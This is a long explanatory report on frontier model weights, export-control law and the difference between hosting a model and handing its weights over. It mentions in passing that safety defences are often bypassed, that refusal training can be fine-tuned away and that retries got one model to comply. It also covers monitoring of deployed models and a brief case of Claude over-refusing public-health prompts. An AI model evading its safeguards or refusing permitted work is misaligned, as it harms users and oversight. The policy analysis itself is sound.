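# Frontier model weights as a national-security asset: hosting a model, handing over its weights, and export control

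## What model weights are and how export control works

An artificial-intelligence model such as Claude or GPT-6 consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. A developer finds the weights by training, which takes thousands of specialised chips for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and stores them in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a usable copy of those files and large enough computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Governments have therefore started to ask whether weights belong under export control, the body of law on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. The United States wrote a licence rule for weights in January 2025 and repealed it in November 2026; China proposed one in October 2026. Developers sell the use of their models to customers all over the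 world, so a good deal of money depends on where the law draws the line between using a model and having its weights.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies those numbers by tables of weights, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, however many questions customers send.

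Training sets the weights, which begin as random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text and compares the model's scores with the token that came next. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this through trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which is a useful threshold for regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

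Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights, using a much smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the French company Mistral trained its Mistral Large 3 model from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune them for a small fraction of the cost of the original training, producing a new set of weights of about the same size.

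To run a model's weights, a holder also needs the architecture (the plan of which numbers to multiply by which, and in what order), inference code that carries out the plan, and chips with enough memory. Export rules differ in which of these pieces they control. The American rule of January 2025 covered weights but, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2025), not necessarily the architecture or the surrounding code. The Chinese draft is broader. It covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and methods for optimising training and speeding up inference, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one", 2026). Of these, the weights are the part that a rival cannot simply write itself, because producing them requires paying for the training.

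The size of a model's weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral lists as an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download), has about 1.05 trillion weights. The file is about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight, or about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes, which is a more precise format. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold either version.

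Developers often round weights to fewer digits, a step called quantisation, because the smaller file runs on cheaper machines, though with some loss of accuracy. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, which take up 675 gigabytes at one byte each. For that format, Mistral's model card lists a single server of H200s or the newer B200s as the hardware required. In a half-byte format the file shrinks to roughly 340 gigabytes, and a server of older H100 or A100 chips is enough. Eight H100s, the usual number in one server, have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, slightly too little for the larger file. The model uses only about 41 billion of its parameters for any given token, which saves computation, but the server still has to hold all 675 billion in memory.

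### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the American controls on civilian items with military uses. An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. Many ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but can be exported without a licence.

The jurisdiction covers every item inside the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is now. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.3 Items subject to the EAR* (2001) already includes both. The jurisdiction also covers foreign goods with more than a small share of American content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain items that have no American content but were made abroad with American technology or equipment. A chip from a factory in Taiwan can fall under American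 law in this way, and the 2025 weights rule extended the idea to weights that a company trains abroad on such chips.

Export controls do not cover published information. The exclusion began with print, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still lists items such as pamphlets, newspapers and children's painting books. Technology in a published patent is also outside the EAR, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. BIS applied the same reasoning to AI when it announced the weights rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), leaving open-weight models uncontrolled.

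The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of the items subject to them. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, so carrying a drive out of the country on a plane counts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, and the item need not physically move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS regards a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorisation.

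Whether a particular movement needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS sorts sensitive items into categories, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In ECCN 4E091, the short-lived category for advanced closed weights (weights that the developer has not published), the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception and need no application. For the rest, BIS states in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show why its case is different. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to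 China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

US export rules sort destinations into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others in this group. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and usually names Macau separately. Several of the AI rules also take into account who owns a company, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company gets the same treatment as its parent.

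An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign national, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees. A "release" triggers the rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing.

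BIS normally changes export licence requirements by publishing a rule in the Federal Register. It can also send one company an is-informed letter, which tells that company that it needs a licence for specified exports from then on. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

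China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The October 2026 draft would add 23 AI technologies to it. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the additions were a proposal open for comment, but that a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

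### A crate and a file

Suppose a dealer in California sells a server full of advanced chips to a data centre in Singapore. Export control suits this sale well. The chips fall into a defined category, and the crate passes through customs with a declared value and a named recipient. Since November 2026, such shipments to Singapore and four other countries have needed a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the data centre later sells the server to a firm in Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if it sells to a neighbour in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer. At every point the server is in one place, where an inspector can look for it. BIS can also set conditions on the product itself. Its January 2026 policy for chip sales to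 China requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product's performance.

If an employee of an AI company sends the one-byte version of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 to a computer in Singapore over a connection of ten gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 14 minutes. It is still an export, because the definition includes transmission. The route doesn't matter, because under the EAR only the destination counts. The sender keeps the file, and the recipient can quickly make ten more copies and send them to ten more countries. Customs will have no record of any of these reexports. Enforcement therefore has to rely on company records and network logs, and so largely on the exporter's honesty and security.

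Weights are also hard to classify in law. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code", the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Weights do not quite fit any of these categories. They are not code written by a programmer or instructions executed by a computer, and a foreign engineer would learn almost nothing by reading them. American law defines technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, which raises the question of what item a general-purpose model is needed for. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), note that the letter to Anthropic did not identify one. In 2025, BIS had avoided this problem by giving weights their own category among technologies.

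Chinese officials also have to decide what counts as exporting a model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) contrasts a model with an ingot of gallium, where the meaning of export is fairly clear. The interim registration duty applies to a list of dealings: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign entity, and anything else the ministry later specifies. This approach works better for a file, because a licence agreement has a date and two parties even when the copying does not. However, it would not cover an employee who steals the weights on a drive.

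A customer in Singapore can send questions to a model on a server in Virginia and get answers without receiving the model's weights, an arrangement with no good parallel in the shipping of physical goods.

### The encryption precedent

The United States was already restricting exports of easily copied software at the start of the 1990s, when its law treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a State Department licence to send one abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread outside the country. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years. During that time MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could buy, scan and turn back into working software. The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

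At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and the EAR. The general definition of an export did not suit encryption, so the drafters wrote a special one. An older text of the regulations, reproduced by Chan Robles, refers to a separate paragraph for encryption code. Under that paragraph, putting the code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out. Lawsuits followed, some on free-speech grounds, and in January 2000 the government relaxed most of the licensing for commercial products and publicly available source code. Encryption still has its own definition of export.

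The precedent shows that the EAR can cover software, and that the government needed special wording to do this. It applies only partly to weights. The mathematics behind PGP was already public, and a competent programmer abroad could have written an equivalent, whereas nobody can reproduce a frontier model's weights from a textbook. Exporting the weights as a printed book, as was done with PGP's source code, would also be impractical, because at 5,000 numbers to a page, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fill about 210 million pages.

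### Chronology

The dates up to early December 2026 come from the law firms already named, BIS (2026), and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

- **13 January 2025:** BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which includes a licence requirement for advanced closed weights.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and begins the process of rescinding it.
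- **Mid-January 2026:** The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote use of controlled items, as reported by Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an is-informed letter covering its Mythos and Fable models.
- **26 June 2026:** A second letter exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
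- **1 July 2026:** Anthropic's customers regain access to Fable 5, with added safeguards.
- **16 October 2026:** China publishes its draft controls on AI technologies and starts interim registration.
- **15 November 2026:** BIS releases an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips; comments on the Chinese draft fall due.
- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule takes effect and removes ECCN 4E091.

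## What separates hosting a model from handing it over

A customer in Singapore gets the same answers whether it sends questions to a model on a server in Virginia or runs the same weights on its own machine. But according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary that has the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. A remote user receives only the answers, which can still be harmful and which a rival can use to train its own model (a practice called distillation), but the developer can stop supplying them at any time.

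### Six powers

Whether a developer is hosting a model or has handed it over depends on who can do the following:

- see use, meaning read the customer's questions and the model's answers, or some record of them
- refuse a request, or a whole customer, by technical means
- update the model or withdraw it
- retrain it
- copy it in a form that runs
- be compelled by a court or government to do any of these

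A government can also compel a host to use these powers. That is a liability for the host, but it belongs on the list because it follows from the other items. A government can only order a company to do what the company is able to do. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 could cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5 because they were using it remotely. A foreign bank with its own copy could have kept using it. At the G7 summit that month, according to the National Law Review, President Macron of France warned that an American power to cut off access overnight would damage the economies building on American AI, and the American companies too.

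A developer that hosts its own model has every power on the list. Anthropic has refused service to whole customers, and said in a February 2026 statement that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Refusing individual requests works less well. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 percent of the time. A host that can see how its model is used can at least notice a successful trick and change its filters, so the powers to see, refuse and update are worth much more together than separately.

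The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude. The order came in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, and customers agree to a usage policy. In the commercial version, Anthropic also runs safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Only the training is inside the weights, and anyone with a copy can remove it by fine-tuning. They can also leave any separate safeguards switched off. The usage policy still applies, but it depends on the holder keeping a promise.

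A customer who receives a usable copy of a model can retrain and copy it, and the developer can no longer see how that copy is used, refuse requests or withdraw access. The developer keeps its original and the ability to train a successor, which matters because a copy does not improve by itself. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot update it like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely, so a holder who wants the newer model has to go back to the developer.

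Once a developer hands over a model's weights, nobody can be sure that every copy has been returned or destroyed. The holder could return the drive, delete the file in front of witnesses and sign a certificate, yet keep a second copy on another machine. To rule that out, an inspector would have to prove that no copy exists anywhere. Hosted access is easy to withdraw or restore. Anthropic's foreign customers got Fable 5 back within three weeks of losing it, and Anthropic could have withdrawn it again the next day. A stray copy of the weights loses value as better models appear, but the developer does not regain control of it.

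### From remote use to a published file

Developers can offer a model in several ways. The simplest is an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. At the other extreme, the developer publishes the weights file. An option between the two is "locked" weights, which the hardware keeps encrypted even from the machine's owner.

Each cell in the table names whoever can exercise the given power over the weights that serve the customer, whether or not the contract allows it. The developer can always copy and retrain its own original weights.

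| Arrangement | See use | Refuse requests | Update or withdraw | Retrain | Copy | Governments that can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API from the developer's country | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's |
| Regional hosting by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's; also the region's, over machines and staff there |
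| Hosting by a large cloud company | Cloud company; developer for some models | Cloud company | Cloud company, with versions from the developer | Cloud company | Cloud company | Those of the cloud company, the developer and the data centre's country |
| Developer-operated site in the customer's country | Developer | Developer | Developer; customer can shut the site | Developer | Developer | Developer's; also the customer's, which can seize the site |
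| Disconnected installation with locked weights | Customer | Only filters fixed at installation | Customer, with versions from the developer | Nobody on site, while the lock holds | Nobody on site, while the lock holds | Customer's, over the machine; developer's, over new versions |
| Customer-held copy under contract | Customer | Customer | Customer, with versions from the developer | Customer | Customer | Customer's; developer's, over new versions |
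| Published weights | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder | Each holder's own |

Moving the developer's machines into the customer's country changes little. The local government gains legal authority over the building and the people in it, and could shut the site or seize the servers. But the developer still reads the traffic, runs the filters and decides which version customers get day to day. The move gives a buyer very little protection from an American order, since the developer's head office can still carry it out.

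### Cloud companies that hold other firms' weights

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers models made by other companies through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon keeps one deployment account per developer in each region where it offers the service. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's inference and training software into those accounts, which the developer cannot access.

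A bank that uses a closed model through Bedrock is using a hosted model, since it never has the weights. But measured by the six powers, the developer has handed the model over to Amazon. Hosting and handing over therefore describe relations between two particular parties, and the same weights can be hosted for one party and handed over to another. It is still reasonable to call the bank's arrangement hosted inference, because Amazon keeps the weights as the developer's agent, though this requires trusting Amazon.

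The cloud company and the developer can also share the ability to see how customers use a model. AWS says on its security page that Bedrock never shares customers' data with model providers, but this promise evidently has exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Bedrock may keep customers' inference data and share it with the developer, and some models are available only with that setting. A developer that cannot access the machines can still require access to the traffic as a condition of supplying the model.

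Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology as well as custody of it. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft retained rights covering model weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code. After an amendment in April 2026, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Because Microsoft's rights are so broad, OpenAI has to rely largely on the contract to limit what Microsoft does.

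An American government can accept these arrangements fairly easily, because it can exercise authority over Amazon and Microsoft as readily as over the developer. But each added custodian has its own employees and machines, so there are more places where somebody could copy the weights. The weights can also leave the country. A model running on machines in a foreign region needs its weights there, so a cloud company can move a copy abroad while still holding it itself.

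When a customer fine-tunes a closed model on Amazon's Bedrock service, this is still hosting, because Amazon carries out the retraining and keeps the weights. The case looks harder because the customer chose the training examples and perhaps nobody else has a model quite like it. AWS makes what it calls a private copy of the model for that customer's exclusive use. The customer can have the copy encrypted under its own key, but AWS requires a grant, a standing permission to use the key, because its service has to decrypt the model to run it. The customer can make the model unusable by withdrawing the key, but this doesn't give it a copy of the weights.

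### Machines the developer cannot reach

Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further role in the deployment. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use.

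In February 2026 the two sides fell out over Anthropic's refusal to drop its usage policy's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One of his under secretaries argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied that it could not do this. In an appeal filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch" for it.

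The government later backed away from the claim. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most counts and found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

With a machine like this, the developer therefore cannot see how the model is used, refuse requests or withdraw it. Whether the developer has handed over the model depends on whether the customer can take the weights out, even if it never tries. If the weights sit on the disk as ordinary files, the customer can copy and retrain them like any other holder. If the hardware keeps them encrypted and the encryption holds, the developer still lacks those three powers, but nobody at the site can copy or retrain the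 model, so the customer cannot spread it.

OpenAI chose to keep more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work, in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, updates its classifiers (programs that flag prohibited uses) and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. That comparison deserves some caution, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was describing its own contract a day after the government had banned Anthropic. If the deployment works as OpenAI describes, though, OpenAI can run classifiers on the traffic to check whether the customer is respecting OpenAI's limits, which the supplier of a static copy cannot do.

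The customer may see the same powers as a threat, because even a helpful host can disrupt its work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the American public-health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A refusal at the wrong moment could be much worse for a military.

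### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the first atomic bombs and still works on nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on Venado inside a classified network, where researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could use it.

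Under the brief public terms, OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment and support nuclear-security work with a "careful and selective review of use cases". OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The review may give OpenAI real influence over how the laboratories use o3, but it works through meetings and clearances. OpenAI cannot block a prompt remotely, and installing a newer model presumably requires another delivery. Officials decided where the model would run and for whom. Vox reports that when they moved Venado to the secure network, they cut off a number of other scientific projects.

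Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's mentions a lock on the weights. Without one, the people who run Venado could copy and retrain o3, and the installation would be a customer-held copy under contract rather than a disconnected installation with locked weights. With or without a lock, OpenAI gave up direct technical control over how the laboratories use the model.

Handing the weights to the laboratory seems to have posed little security risk. The laboratory already protects nuclear secrets, some of which it keeps on magnetic tape rather than on any accessible network, and it may well guard a file better than the company that made it. It also works for the American government, so the copy stayed in the country and a foreign government would have no ordinary way to demand it. The danger of a copy depends a great deal on who has it. Delivering the same weights to a private data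 centre abroad would have raised most of the concerns behind export control.

### Two kinds or a scale

Most of the powers come in degrees. A developer may see every prompt, a sample, or nothing until the customer reports a problem. It may be able to block a request immediately, or only object at the next review. Companies can also divide the powers between them, as AWS and its suppliers do. On this view, hosting a model and handing it over differ by degree, and a single legal line between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

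Copying is different because either someone outside the developer's control can make a working copy or no one can. A person who can copy the model also soon gains the other powers. They can run it on a machine with no monitor, train away its refusals, ignore any request to return it, and move it to a country whose courts will not help the developer. The other powers do not lead to copying in the same way. For example, a customer with complete privacy on a locked machine still cannot run the model on a second machine.

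There are therefore two kinds of arrangement, depending on whether the customer can copy the weights, and each covers a range of cases. When the weights are locked, it is uncertain which kind an installation belongs to. If an expert team could extract them in a month, the customer already has something close to a copy, and the developer may find this out only after the weights have been extracted.

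For a government worried about an adversary getting a frontier model, the power to copy matters most, because whoever holds a free copy can add machines and pass the file on. The powers to see and refuse matter too, since harm comes from use. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may get what it needs from a publicly available model without ever obtaining the weights. A locked machine in a distant bunker might also help its owner do terrible things unobserved. But the damage can still be limited in both cases, because the host can close an account and the locked machine can do only as much work as its chips allow.

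A customer worried about losing service will care more about whether the provider can withdraw the model. Macron and Hegseth both complained about this. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, although Anthropic could not access the models his department was already using.

### What a contract can add

A developer can hand over a copy of the weights and forbid the holder to copy them, retrain them or use them for certain purposes. Companies often license valuable secrets on such terms, and Microsoft's licence suggests that the approach can work for weights. The Claude Gov dispute offers some further support. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, yet the department spent the winter trying to negotiate them away, which it probably would not have done if it thought them meaningless.

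The same contract protects a company that hosts its model much more than one that hands over a copy. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Department of War if the department broke the terms. Because OpenAI runs the model, it could then cut off the department's access. A supplier that terminates the licence for a copy has a legal claim against the holder, but the holder can still run the model.

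To pursue that claim, the supplier first has to learn about the breach. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it would depend on a whistleblower, a journalist or an agreed inspection. An inspector can read logs and count machines, but the holder may control the logs and have machines elsewhere. The supplier then needs a court with authority over the holder, which is hard to find if the holder is a foreign state with immunity from suit. If the court rules for the supplier, it can only award damages or order the holder to delete the file, and someone has to check that the holder has deleted it.

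The parties may also have very unequal power. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to obtain its services without the restrictions. The court's judgment came six months after his announcement. It concerned retaliation and fair procedure, so it did not settle whether Anthropic could have enforced its usage policy against a department that ignored it. The judge also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

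Anthropic's main leverage was the department's need for continued service and later models. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months while the department switched. For the same reason, any customer that wants the next model and has assets within a court's reach is likely to honor a contract. A contract offers little protection against a holder that needs only one copy of the weights and never expects to deal with the developer again.

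## Why governments treat a copy of the weights as sensitive

A contract would do little to restrain a foreign intelligence service that had obtained a copy of the weights. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its licence rule for weights in January 2025, it warned that wider access to better models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons and carry out powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, took the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models as a sign that the US government had begun to treat models as strategic assets in their own right.

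The argument for treating a copy as sensitive has four premises:

1. Frontier models have abilities that matter for national security.
2. Training such a model is expensive, and running it is cheap.
3. A copy works as well as the original.
4. Whoever holds a copy can remove its safeguards.

If all four are true, a rival with a copy gets most of the model's benefit for little of its cost.

### What frontier models can do

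The evidence is best for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into practice systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. AISI also simulates a company's network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

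AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model finished that attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's because they had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with a foothold inside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

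OpenAI made that stronger claim in September about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A model earns the rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and its incentives are mixed because the rating makes Astra look very capable, but safety work delayed parts of the model's development and release.

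In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It found Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The first premise therefore looks sound for hacking, though the public evidence about well-defended targets comes mainly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the model.

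The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests cannot show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of this question. Novices who had a model's help did not complete the full series of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from the models of late 2026. Governments are acting on a risk that nobody has yet measured in the laboratory with current models.

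There is also a little evidence on conventional weapons. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, asked models from four developers for technical information about military equipment. According to Just Security, every model produced information in at least one category that American arms-export law would probably control. The testers did not try to bypass the safeguards, but they did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

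### What it costs to train a model and to run one

The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 78 gigabytes to spare. That is tight, because the memory must also hold intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and long tasks produce a lot of them. Two servers, with 16 chips in total, are more realistic.

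Frontier developers train on far larger machines. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, each matching the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at about the same speed, so the two servers count as 16 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre had 100,000 in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, in 2026.

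Training time is a fairer comparison, because a developer might use only part of a data centre for one model. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. Sixteen H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate they would need about 330 years to train GPT-5, while 100,000 H200s at the same percentage of peak speed would need 19 days. Neither figure includes failed runs or preliminary experiments, which the holder of a copy also does not have to repeat.

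Using a model for a single operation costs very little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one attempt on a simulated network, limited to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's list price. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

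Serving the public still takes many chips. If the two servers together produce 5,000 tokens a second and each user needs 50, they can serve 100 people at once. Serving a million at once would take 20,000 servers, or 160,000 chips. These speeds are illustrative, but with any realistic numbers a copy of the weights gives a rival company only a small part of what it needs to compete with OpenAI for customers.

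The second premise therefore depends on what the rival wants to do. A hacking unit might run a few hundred attempts a month, which two servers could perhaps handle. A government that wanted a model to read everybody's messages would need about as many chips as a large commercial service, and an open model might well be good enough for the reading. A stolen copy of a frontier model adds much less to mass surveillance than to cyber operations.

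### Perfect copies and removable safeguards

A file can be copied without losing any information. The holder can confirm this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if even one digit of the file does.

The rival gets an exact copy of one version of the model. Someone who took the Mythos Preview weights AISI tested in April would have missed the improvement AISI measured in May. The rival would also lack any software the developer has built around the model. AISI used a simple set of tools in its main series of cyber tests and notes that better tools and a larger token allowance would raise the scores. A competent team could write its own software for a tiny fraction of the cost of training, so these gaps weaken the third premise only slightly.

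The fourth premise is well supported. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI confirms that a person with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

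A developer could try to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, for example by removing certain biology papers from the training data. That may work for narrow subjects, and someone with a copy would then have no safeguard to remove. It seems less likely to work for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of software that makes a model useful to programmers.

### How quickly a copy loses value

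In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest model could complete tasks about six times as long (2^(12/4.7)) as a copy of a frontier model from a year earlier could. The estimate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and because the two newest models did better than the trend predicted. If progress has sped up, a copy will fall behind sooner.

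A rival can also download an open-weight model for free, so a stolen copy is valuable only to the extent that it outperforms the best of those. The most readily quoted estimate of that advantage, published by Epoch AI in May 2026, is that open models trail the closed frontier by four months. Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, scored it on an index that combines many benchmarks, and looked for the latest date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as level even if it comes out ahead in only 5 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

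Other measurements mostly give longer lags. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and those from almost seven months earlier on a simulated network. The lag for open models released during most of 2025 had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies ran the open models badly in the private tests.

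For cyber ability, six or seven months is probably a better estimate than four. Even that may be too low for the most valuable thefts. As Epoch points out, leading developers do not always release their best models, so a thief inside a laboratory might find a model well ahead of any the public has seen.

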